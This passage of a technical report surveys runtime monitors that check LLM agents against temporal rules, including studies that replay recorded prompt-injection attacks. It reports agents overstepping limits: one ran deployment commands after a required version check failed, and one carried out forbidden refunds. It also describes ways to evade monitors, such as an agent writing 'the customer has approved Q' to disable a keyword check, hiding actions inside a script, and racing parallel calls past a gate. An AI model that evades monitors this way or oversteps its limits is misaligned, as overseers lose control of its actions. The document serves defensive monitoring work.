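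The first report is the easiest to leave out, and leaving it out is dangerous because the agent then appears to have obeyed a rule that never came into force. Researchers in formal verification call this *vacuous* satisfaction. The standard example, which Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) use in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, is a system that satisfies "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment" because it never generates any requests. Gurfinkel and Chechik call such results a serious problem in practice because they mislead engineers into thinking that a system is correct.

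According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described the problem in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it. Two years later, Kupferman and Vardi defined vacuity more generally: a formula holds vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result. This gives an easy test for a monitor. An engineer can replace "the assistant sends a notice" in Rule B with an act that can never happen, then run the rule over last month's trace again. If the trace still passes, no failure in it tested the rule. *Bounded Loops* adds that automatic vacuity detection exists for temporal formulas, but the hand-written checks around AI agents have no equivalent.

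Vacuous rules are common enough to worry about. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) found that 12 of 113 independently written access-control clauses were vacuous, meaning they covered no requests. One of the policies restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. Three people or programs formalised that sentence independently and faithfully, and all three clauses were vacuous. The researchers also tried writing six clauses with the informal names in the policy's prose instead of the names in the data. All six were vacuous, and they passed the check for wrongly denied requests because they denied no requests.

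The same mistake would disable a monitor for Rule B. If the monitor looks for an event called "transfer failed" but the payment software records "payment declined", it will never report a breach. At a bank where some transfers fail every day, a report of "not triggered" for a whole month would expose the mistake.

Some recent work on agents already reports results this way. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) classes each rule as satisfied, violated or not applicable. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports how often each rule applied alongside the number of violations. One rule had no violations in the 456 runs where it applied, and another had none in 181. These are much stronger results than no violations in three runs would be. Counting applicable runs reveals rules that are never tested, but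 it doesn't reveal rules that require too little. The rule that applied in 181 runs required the agent only to check usage before refuelling, and in one run the agent checked and then refuelled contrary to its own reading.

### Choosing an engine

**Automata.** A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, and each event moves it from one state to the next. In a monitor, each state has a verdict. An automaton for one instance of Rule B needs four states, one for each of the four reports, and a clock that starts when the transfer fails. Automata are fast because each event requires only one lookup. They are also predictable because software can build them from a formula and analyse them before the agent runs, for example to find states from which the monitor can never reach a definite verdict.

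Automata can also look ahead, which let De Giacomo and colleagues' monitor report a conflict between two constraints before the run had violated either. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) points out that monitors for MFOTL generally do not do this. However, an ordinary automaton cannot store data such as a payee's name, so the monitor needs a separate copy of the automaton for each transfer or payee and a table to send each event to the right copy.

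**First-order temporal monitors.** MonPoly handles that table itself, which makes it the natural choice for Rule A. The rule stays a single line that an auditor can read, and the same engine can check every rule. Kekatos and colleagues chose MonPoly because their rules combined payees and recipients with time windows. They judged two alternatives, TeSSLa and RTLola, to be stronger at numerical calculations but weaker at matching names across events. DejaVu handles data but needs an extension for time windows.

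An operator can also check one engine against another. Kekatos and colleagues ran their untimed rules through MonPoly, DejaVu and VeriMon, and all three flagged the same traces. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly's core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The same method can test a hand-written monitor. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) used MonPoly to confirm the verdicts of a custom monitor, which took about 1.4 microseconds for calls that needed only a table lookup.

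**Semantic-web rule engines.** T-NORM, the framework by Fornara and colleagues, translates each rule into three "if-then" rules for a general rule engine. For Rule B, they would work as follows:

1. If a transfer fails, calculate the deadline and create a record of the obligation.
2. If the assistant sends a notice about that transfer before the deadline, mark the record as fulfilled.
3. If the deadline arrives and the record is not fulfilled, mark it as violated.

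The first rule calculates the deadline, so the deadline can depend on the triggering event, which MFOTL's fixed intervals do not allow. T-NORM also stores events in OWL, a standard language for describing categories and how they relate. If the OWL description states that reproducing an audio file is a way of using it, a ban on use automatically covers reproduction. Similarly, a bank could declare that a standing order is a kind of transfer, and Rule A would apply to standing orders unchanged.

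OWL cannot detect a missed deadline on its own. Under its open-world assumption, a fact that is absent from the record may still be true, so a missing payment record does not imply that nobody paid. T-NORM therefore leaves deadlines to the third "if-then" rule. Fornara and colleagues tested a prototype on several types of rule, but they translated the rules by hand and reported no speed measurements. T-NORM suits operators whose rules refer to broad categories of action better than those who have to process thousands of events a second.

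**Structured English.** The people who know what a rule should require often cannot write it as a formula. Mirani's *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* extends FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into logic. A person writes the rule in the form "if … then …, unless … in which case …", and the tool produces an LTL formula and a monitoring program. In the main example, a care robot must open the window if the user asks. If the user is underdressed, the robot must instead refuse and explain why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it must open the window. The program works out which obligations apply and reports a violation for each one that the robot was not observed to carry out.

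This format makes exceptions easy to read, but a chain of "unless" clauses can be ambiguous. Mirani notes that researchers parse such chains in two different ways, so an operator should check the generated formula against a few test cases. The larger limitation is that the tool cannot represent time yet. Every obligation takes effect immediately, so it cannot express the ten minutes in Rule B.

An operator can use different engines for different rules. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, sends each monitor the events it needs and converts the monitors' verdicts into a common form. In one experiment it combined a temporal monitor, which checked for an approval and a recent checkpoint before a repair, with an ordinary program that inspected the contents and destination of a report. Removing either monitor left some of the requirements unchecked. For the payments assistant, MonPoly could handle all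 three rules as they stand. If the bank began to vary the deadline for notices, a hand-written table or a T-NORM rule would suit Rule B better.

The quality of the events probably affects the verdicts more than the choice of engine does. Luvini and colleagues tested their monitor on 1,495 artificial situations with known answers, including responses that missed the deadline by half a second, and it was right every time. They then ran it on three hours of real radio traffic containing 12 violations, using a language model to turn the transcribed speech into events. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of violations found and has a maximum of 1. With the same rules and monitor, the score was 0.85 with the best language model and 0.36 with the worst.

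## Finding triggers and compliance in an AI agent's record

The formula for Rule A uses the predicates transfer(x) and approve(x). A predicate is a statement that is true or false of an event, such as "this is a transfer to Q". An agent's record contains calls to tools with names such as "send_money", their results, and messages in ordinary language, so software first has to translate these into the rule's predicates. The monitor checks only the translation, so a mistake in it can make the verdict wrong.

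### From tool calls to predicates

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) calls this step grounding and lists the tests it can use. Some tests check for a call to a particular tool, a pattern in an argument or result, or a permission the caller has. Others compare numbers, such as the amount in an argument or the count of calls so far. Grounding doesn't use a language model, so the same record always gives the same result. In one example, a policy requires approval before a refund and limits refunds to $42. The agent has approval and proposes a refund of $50. "The agent calls the refund tool" is true and "the amount is at most $42" is false, so the monitor reports a violation before the refund goes through.

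Tests on a call can run before the tool executes, but tests on its result can run only after the tool returns it. Rule B depends on the result, because until it comes back, a transfer that will fail looks the same as one that will succeed. If the translation covered only calls, the translated record of the payments assistant's morning would contain two transfers and no failure, and Rule B would never come into force.

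Ferrando divides the translation into projection, which selects the fields a monitor may read, and abstraction, which turns those fields into the monitor's input. He also gives a condition for whether enough information survives. Let obs(τ) be the translation of a trace τ, and b(τ) the correct answer about the rule. For any two traces that can occur, the translation is sufficient if:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′)

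Two traces with the same translation must have the same correct answer. Otherwise, a monitor that reads only the translation can't be right about both. A translation for Rule A that drops the payee's name fails this test. "Approve P, pay P" and "approve P, pay Q" both become "approve, pay", but only the second is a breach. The translation can safely drop the amount, because Rule A doesn't depend on it.

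A translation can also add events that never happened. Ferrando warns that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. If the software searches all messages for the word "approved", the assistant can in effect switch off Rule A for Q by writing "the customer has approved Q".

The effect on the verdict depends on which predicate is wrong:

| Error in translation | Effect on the verdict |
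|---|---|
| Counts some other event as an approval of Q | Misses the breach of Rule A |
| Misses the user's approval of P | Reports a false breach of Rule A |
| Counts a balance enquiry as a transfer | May report a false breach of Rule A |
| Misses the failed transfer | Rule B never comes into force, so misses the late notice |
| Counts a marketing email as the notice | Misses the breach of Rule B and never applies Rule C |
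| Misses a notice sent on time | Reports a false breach of Rule B, then requires a ticket under Rule C |

Errors that hide breaches are harder to find in practice than errors that cause false alarms, because they give an operator no alarm to investigate. An operator who investigates a false alarm will discover the mistake.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested this kind of translation on a large scale without running an agent. They took recordings that other researchers had already published, translated each into events, and replayed the events through MonPoly, the temporal-logic engine discussed above. The recordings came from three test sets:

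- **AgentDojo** contains attacks in which somebody plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. The main analysis used runs by GPT-4o without added defences. These comprised 6,680 attacked runs, of which 1,931 attacks succeeded, and 123 benign runs with no attack.
- **STAC** contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step.
- **R-Judge** contains 571 agent records, which its creators labelled safe or unsafe.

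The translation used keywords in the names of tools. A tool with "delete" in its name counted as destructive, and one with "confirm" or "approve" in its name counted as an approval. Kekatos and colleagues then wrote five general obligations, each requiring an approval before a certain class of action:

| Obligation | Class of action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | Destructive or irreversible | Delete, cancel, purge |
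| O2 | Removal of protection | Disable, unlock |
| O3 | Financial | Transfer, pay |
| O4 | Export of information | Send, share, upload |
| O5 | Operation or configuration of a system | Set, execute, adjust a device |

For rule O3, the monitor searched for financial(a) ∧ ¬◆approved(a), meaning a financial action with no approval at any earlier point in the run. The other four rules had the same form. A run counted as flagged if any of the five rules fired, except in STAC, where a rule had to fire on the final harmful step.

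| Recordings | Flagged by the set of five rules |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The benign sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 22.0% to 37.8%. Even at the low end, the rules would interrupt more than a fifth of ordinary tasks. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could select runs for a person to review but should not block actions.

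These figures measure how well the rules identify attacks, not how well the monitor detects breaches. When a benign run made a payment with no recorded approval, O3 fired correctly, because the run did breach O3 as written. Kekatos and colleagues therefore use the term "benign firing rate". To measure the monitor's false-alarm rate for breaches, an operator would need recordings in which someone had labelled the breaches.

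### Why the rules became a list of risky actions

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so ¬◆approved(a) is true everywhere. The formula for O3 therefore reduces to financial(a), and the monitor flags every payment. The formulas for the other four obligations reduce in the same way. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks, but they also flagged 19 of 24 benign runs, because moving money is a banking assistant's normal job. In the travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

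Better software could not find the missing approvals in AgentDojo, because the users had no chance to give any. An approval has to respond to a proposal, but in every AgentDojo run the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. STAC's users send an average of 2.6 messages per run, so approval is possible there. Kekatos and colleagues searched those messages for wording that grants permission and found it in 39 of the 483 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3.

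None of the three test sets records timestamps either, only the order of calls. They therefore can't be used to test rules with a 24-hour window or a 10-minute deadline, including Rules A, B and C. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test timed rules. Those tests show that the engine applies time limits correctly, but not how often real agents exceed them. The missing times are a defect of these test sets, not of agent software in general. OpenAI's traces, for example, include start and end times.

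For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents under a policy that requires them to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. Users send about seven messages per run. In 1,039 of the recordings (52.5%), the user gave permission in words before the agent made the change. In all 1,039, the permission followed an agent message with no tool call, as one would expect if the agent had proposed something and waited.

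The other 47.5% of runs can't all be counted as breaches of the policy, because only 88.7% of the runs contained a change at all, and some users may have agreed in words that the search missed. The 52.5% does show that an approval rule could be tested properly on recordings like these. But none of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so a translation based only on tool names would find none. τ-bench also doesn't label attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not calculate a detection rate for it.

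### A rule that uses the payee's history

Although AgentDojo has no approvals, its banking runs do identify payees. Kekatos and colleagues used this to write a narrower rule, which fires only on a transfer to somebody who has not already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p)

The following figures compare this rule with O3 alone, using only the banking runs. They are not comparable with the 70.1% and 29.3% above, for which a run counts as flagged if any of five rules fires.

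| Single rule, banking runs | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| O3 (any financial action without approval) | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Payee rule | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

The payee rule removed nearly half of the benign alarms but lowered detection by about nine percentage points. A similar rule for email, which fires only when the recipient is missing from the user's contacts, lowered the benign alarm rate on office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

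With only 25 benign banking runs, the improvement comes from five cases. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled 700 benign banking runs by various models. The payee rule cleared 75 runs that O3 had flagged and flagged none that O3 had cleared. They report this difference as highly significant, but its direction was certain in advance, because the payee rule can fire only where O3 does. The size of the reduction is more informative. The median across 22 models was 8 percentage points, so the 20 points for GPT-4o are at the favourable end.

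A rule like this depends on the accuracy of the history it uses. If an outsider can write to that history, it is untrustworthy unless the monitor ties it to a lookup the agent itself made.

### How accurate the translation was

To check the keyword method, Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand without looking at the detection results. The method assigned 84% of the labels it should have (recall of 0.84), and 90% of the labels it assigned were correct (precision of 0.90).

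A single bad keyword can make detection much worse. The original list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge". It also matched the last three letters of "Slack", the workplace chat service, so every call to "invite_user_to_slack" or "remove_user_from_slack" counted as an approval. Each of these 595 calls suppressed all later alarms in its run. After the researchers corrected this, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

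More accurate labels can increase false alarms as well as detections. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the keyword labels for the 54 tools with the correct ones, the share of successful AgentDojo attacks flagged by the five rules rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but the share of benign runs flagged also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%. The correct labels identified risky actions that the keywords had missed. No run contained an approval to excuse those actions, so each one set off an alarm in both attacks and benign runs.

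Researchers who study many agents at once have some reason to use keywords, but an operator with one agent does not. The payments assistant needs only a few tools, so the bank can label each of them by hand. It can then run one approved transfer, one unapproved transfer and one failure to check that the right events appear.

### The fields a record needs

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in an agent's record. Agent software already has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it should add little overhead. The last three columns show which fields the payments assistant's rules need.

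| Field | Content | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When the event happened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| actor | Who did it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| tool | The function called | No | No | No |
| action | The kind of act, such as a transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| object | The thing acted on, such as transfer 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| recipient | Who receives the money or message | Yes | Yes | No |
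| source | Where the data came from | No | No | No |
| approval_id | The approval that the act relies on | Optional | No | No |
| session_id | The conversation or run | No | No | No |
| state_before | The situation before the act | No | No | No |
| state_after | The situation after the act | No | Yes | No |
| trust_domain | Whether the data comes from a trusted system | No | No | No |

Rule B needs "state_after" because the list has no separate field for a tool's result, and a failed transfer has to be recorded somewhere. The column for Rule C applies only if the monitor has already established the breach of Rule B. Otherwise, Rule C also needs everything Rule B needs.

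The "actor" field has to identify the particular customer, as the monitor's table does. The "session_id" field can't replace it, because Rule A accepts an approval from the previous evening, which may have been given in another conversation.

For Rule A, "approval_id" is optional if the record has a separate event for each approval that includes the customer, payee and time. It would become necessary if the bank decided that each approval covers only one transfer. The payee rule, which accepts account history as evidence, also needs "source" and "trust_domain".

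Adding a field to the record does not guarantee that it will contain anything. Kekatos and colleagues point out that "approval_id" stays empty if the agent never stops to ask for approval.

### Rules about meaning

A bank might also tell its assistant, "If the user seems distressed, offer to connect them to a person." None of the twelve fields records distress. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem when they turned the policies of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, into formal rules. They kept 37 rules that a program could check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. One of the simplest forbids the agent from sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97–99% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successful. A program can count these breaches perfectly, but few operators would worry about them as much as about a failure to offer a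 distressed customer help.

Researchers disagree about how much fixed tests can achieve here. Kekatos and colleagues attribute their low detection rate on R-Judge to records whose harm lies only in the meaning of the text, such as unsafe advice, and expect no other checker built on fixed rules to do better. Xiao and colleagues did much better on the same 571 records, finding 87.0% of the unsafe ones with a precision of 97.0%. They had written their rules from R-Judge's list of risks, so the rules might do worse elsewhere. Still, their result suggests that rules for specific risks can detect many more unsafe records than five general ones. The unsafe records they missed were again those whose harm depended on meaning.

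The usual alternative is to have a language model judge the conversation. The study closest to the distress rule, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. VERA-MH first checks whether the user said anything that suggests a risk, which is the trigger, and then rates the chatbot's response on several points. If there was no sign of risk, the rating is "Not Relevant".

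The researchers simulated 90 conversations, with language models playing the users. Three clinicians rated each one, and a language model rated it with the same form. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians. It was 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' majority view, and between 0.77 and 0.82 for three other models.

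The models were less reliable on the worst conduct. When the clinicians' consensus rating was "High Potential for Harm", the models gave the same rating 77.4% to 84.9% of the time, depending on the model.

Two features of the study limit what a bank could infer from it. Everyone involved, including the clinicians, worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, and shared training may have raised their agreement. Only 13.9% of the clinicians' ratings of the simulated users recorded no suicide risk, so the study gives little evidence of how often a model would flag distress where there is none. That error rate matters to a bank because most of its customers are not in distress.

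An earlier version of the same evaluation, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), did far worse. The model's ratings matched those of individual clinicians only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the question. The model rated 88% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice, while the clinicians rated 46% that way. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 36% to 48% of the time, compared with about 75% in the 2026 study. A better model cannot explain why the clinicians agreed more, so clearer questions and training for the clinicians probably account for part of the improvement.

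In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a language model a vaguer question, whether a flight-booking agent had broken four written policies, then had two people label 208 of the cases. The people disagreed on one case. On the other 207, the model agreed with them only 39.6% of the time, which is close to chance given how often each side reported violations (Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha, was 0.084). The model reported violations in 77% of cases and the people in 20%. It missed only 4 real violations but reported 121 that had not occurred.

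The most serious of the four policies was a conditional rule that required the user's explicit confirmation before any action that changes data. None of the violations the model reported under this rule were real. The agent spent nearly all its time searching for flights and hardly ever changed data, so it almost never triggered the rule. A simple program that looked for changes without a preceding confirmation reported no violations.

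Before comparing the model with people, the researchers had checked only its consistency. It gave the same label more than 90% of the time on repeated runs, so it usually made the same mistakes each time.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so we cannot be sure why their results differ so much, but one likely reason is the form of the question. Bentley and colleagues gave their model 30 specific items and let it answer that an item was not relevant. Mishra and colleagues gave their model a one-sentence policy and two possible answers, violation or no violation, so it could not report that the rule had never been triggered.

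It therefore seems best to have the model judge as little as possible. For a rule about changes to data, a program can find the change, and the model only has to judge whether an earlier message gave consent. For the distress rule, the model has to judge the trigger, but it can do so one message at a time and record each sign of distress as an event. An ordinary monitor can then check whether the agent offered the help of a person in time.

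Asking about one rule at a time avoids another common error. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave models a whole set of guidelines and asked which guideline applied to each of the agent's turns and whether the agent had violated it. Some of the guidelines were conditional, such as "when the user requests a human agent, transfer immediately". The 318 simulated conversations covered airlines, healthcare and insurance. The researchers had secretly altered some of the agent's instructions, so they knew where the violations were. The ranges below cover the three fields.

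| Judge | Compliant turns judged correctly, with the right guideline | Violations detected | Conversations judged without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7–92.9% | 77.7–83.9% | 28.4–47.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.7–92.4% | 90.6–95.3% | 49.1–57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2–87.3% | 81.8–90.4% | 21.2–39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87.1–89.1% | 86.6–88.7% | 39.4–51.5% |

The last column is a demanding measure because conversations average more than 16 turns and a single mistake makes the whole conversation count as wrong. The violations were also unusually hard to detect, because the researchers had searched for ones that a model would overlook. Newer models may well do better. The figures do not separate conditional guidelines from other guidelines.

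Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5's most common error was choosing the wrong guideline, which accounted for 70.3% of the violations it missed. In those cases the agent's faulty reply resembled a different step of the procedure, and GPT-5 applied that step's guideline. A monitor that checks only the distress rule gives the model no other guideline to choose, though the model can still be wrong about whether the user is distressed.

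Yang and colleagues trained the small Qwen model in the last row (8 billion parameters) on 1,400 airline examples. It detected more violations than GPT-5 in all three fields, including the two it was not trained on. An operator with enough labelled conversations may therefore do better with a small specialised judge than with a large general one.

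## Checking before an action or after it

At 09:50 the payments assistant sent money to payee Q, whom the user had never approved. A monitor that checks the event afterwards can report the breach of Rule A within milliseconds, but the money has already gone. If software runs the same check after the model makes the call but before the call is executed, the bank can refuse the call and prevent the breach.

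Rule B requires a notice within 10 minutes of a failed transfer. The assistant breached it at 09:15 by doing nothing, so there was no call that a check could have refused.

| When the check runs | Unapproved transfer to Q (Rule A) | Missing notice (Rule B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before each call | Stops the transfer | Has no call to stop |
| As events arrive, with a clock | Reports the transfer at 09:50, after the payment | Can warn before 09:15 and reports the breach at 09:15 |
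| In an audit that night | Reports the transfer that night | Reports the breach that night |

The audit ranks below earlier checks in every respect except coverage. It covers more because it can apply rules written after the action, use evidence that arrived later, and spend minutes on a check that would be too slow to run before each call.

### What blocking requires

Ferrando distinguishes events that only report activity from events that software emits while it holds an operation and waits for a verdict. A monitor can block an operation only if the software holds it. A monitor on a passive connection, which only reports activity, may receive the same call at the same moment, but the call goes ahead whatever the verdict.

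He also proves when blocking works. Let u be the sequence of actions completed so far, x the action now waiting, and L the set of sequences that obey the rule. The gate releases x only if the sequence u followed by x is in L. The empty sequence is in L, and each release produces another sequence in L, so the completed actions always obey the rule. The proof needs four conditions:

1. Every action passes through the gate.
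2. The gate checks each action against the true history of completed actions, with no other action slipping in between the check and the release.
3. The gate rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose the bank allows two transfers a day, the assistant has made one, and it now requests two more in parallel. Each request is within the limit when the gate checks it, so both go through and the assistant makes three transfers that day. Rule A has a similar weakness. If the user approved P at 09:00 yesterday and the assistant proposes a transfer at 08:58 today, the approval is still valid, but it expires before the money moves if the call then waits five minutes for a person to review it. The gate therefore has to check again when it releases the call.

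The fourth condition requires deciding what happens when the monitor crashes or times out. Refusing the call makes sense for a transfer to a new payee, but not for the notice under Rule B, because a refusal would itself cause a breach.

Ferrando also separates attempts from completed actions. If the gate stops the transfer to Q, the attempt belongs in the audit log, but the assistant has made no forbidden transfer. If the monitor treats the attempt as a permanent breach and the policy is to block on every breach, the gate would also refuse the next transfer to P. The gate should check whether the current request is permitted, given the history. Resetting the monitor after each refusal is a risky shortcut because it can erase the approvals that later decisions depend on.

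The bank also has to decide whether a refused transfer counts as a failed one. If it does, every refusal triggers Rule B and starts a ten-minute clock.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call during generation. An operator might allow the agent to open an order only if it has already looked up the user and the order belongs to that user. Once the model has written a tool name and its arguments, Agent-C passes the trace, the proposed call and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver determines whether any continuation of the run could still comply. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. This fine-grained rewriting needs token probabilities, which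 commercial providers do not expose, so Agent-C has their models start again from the beginning.

The researchers tested it on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. Conformance is the share of runs that obeyed the policy, and utility is the share that obeyed it and also completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Conformance, unguarded | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, unguarded | Utility, Agent-C |
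|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

In another 17 retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. On benign tasks, Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time from 333 to 480 seconds.

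Agent-C is built never to release a call that breaks the encoded rules, so its perfect conformance scores are not very surprising. Some of the gain in utility comes from how utility is defined, since an unguarded run that completes the task but breaks the policy scores zero. Still, the guarded agents completed a larger share of tasks without breaking the policy, which is what an operator wants.

A bigger concern is that Agent-C relies on the agent to record approvals. The researchers added a tool to τ-bench for this, and their rules require the agent to call it before actions such as cancelling an order. The rules therefore guarantee only that the agent recorded an approval, not that the customer gave one. For Rule A, the approval event should come from the bank's own app.

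### One solver query for each rule

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the rules that come with agent "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A language model drafts formal rules from a skill's documentation, and the checking is then done without a language model.

VIGIL turns the trace and the waiting call into a list of facts, then gives the solver one query for each rule, asking whether the facts and the rule can be true together. If they can't, the run breaks the rule, and the solver identifies the conflicting event. Without its 24-hour limit, Rule A would be:

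prec(transfer ∧ payee = x, approve ∧ payee = x)

Every transfer to a payee needs an earlier approval of the same payee. At 09:50 the facts include a transfer to Q but no earlier approval of Q. This breaks the rule, so VIGIL blocks the call.

The researchers compared VIGIL with other methods on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation. AgentSpec evaluates a rule when the agent proposes a particular action, and Progent allows only tool calls on a permitted list.

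| Method | Violating runs detected (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run. Drafting the rules took 4.05 seconds of that, and an operator could do it once per skill and store the result. The solver took 0.27 seconds.

These runs were probably easier to judge than everyday ones, because Li and colleagues labelled a run as violating only when they could identify both the broken obligation and the events responsible, and discarded ambiguous cases. One of VIGIL's three misses shows how Ferrando's first condition can fail. The agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original without the required integrity check. All of this happened inside the script, so the trace contained a single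 harmless-looking call.

In a second study, VIGIL raised 44 alerts in 216 runs of published skill packages, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. One package from the software company Databricks includes a rule that the agent must stop if its command-line tool is missing or out of date. The version check did not return the required result, but the agent ran deployment commands anyway. The researchers had replaced the real commands with stand-ins that only wrote to a log, so they tested which calls VIGIL would have blocked but not how the agents would have reacted.

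### Contracts and deontic rules

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, represents each rule as a contract with two parts. The assumption covers the agent's surroundings, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. The guarantee covers the agent, for example that it keeps refunds within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor can report a broken assumption instead of a breach by the agent. The computation needed for each check does not grow with the length of the trace, because ContrAgent carries forward only the part of each formula not yet settled.

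For a live test, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 customer-service tasks from each of SOPBench's seven fields. The policy permits some of the tasks and forbids others.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | None |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
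| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second language model blocked almost everything, including most permitted tasks. Putting the policy in the prompt worked fairly well for short policies, but with ten or more constraints the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. The results of prompting also depended heavily on the model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, ContrAgent did not make the weaker model more capable, and completion of permitted tasks with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%.

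When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the agent a message stating which rule the call would have broken and what to do first. On healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent sometimes did not try again after receiving the message.

ContrAgent did less well on recorded runs. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs, its contracts caught about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential predicate raised that rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the remaining misses to behaviour that no contract covered.

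The Normative Supervisor checks the actions available to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties. It translates the current situation and the rulebook into defeasible deontic logic, the logic of priorities and exceptions described earlier, and a theorem prover derives which actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Software can then remove the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* instead uses the prover's conclusions during training to decide when to penalize the agent.

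The Normative Supervisor suits agents that must choose exactly one move at every step, as in many games. For such an agent, an obligation to make one move is equivalent to a ban on all the others, so a filter can enforce both. A language-model agent can instead finish its turn and do nothing.

### When the breach is a missing act

Agent-C, VIGIL and ContrAgent can all represent a rule such as "after a refund, send a confirmation". Because the rule has no deadline, they cannot detect a breach until the run ends. Agent-C then uses the solver to check whether the run may stop, and if a required action is still missing, it marks the run as having ended in error. Its proof of compliance covers only runs that end without that mark. ContrAgent first reminds the agent of all outstanding actions, then records a failure for any that remain undone.

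The end of the session is the wrong time to check Rule B, because the session may run past the rule's deadline. A reminder at the end is useful if the conversation with the account holder finishes at 09:07, but if the conversation continues until 11:00, the reminder comes an hour and three quarters late.

None of the test rules printed in the three papers is an obligation with a deadline in clock time. The test rules that Kamath and colleagues print are preconditions, and Agent-C's "after" rules have no time limit. VIGIL can demand a response within a set number of events, but three events may take a second or an hour. ContrAgent's software can read the time since an event, but Xiao and colleagues leave clock time out of their formal model. The high scores above are therefore evidence about rules like Rule A, mostly without its 24-hour window, and not about Rule B. AgenticRei, discussed earlier,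 can track obligations like Rule B, but the evidence for it consists of worked examples.

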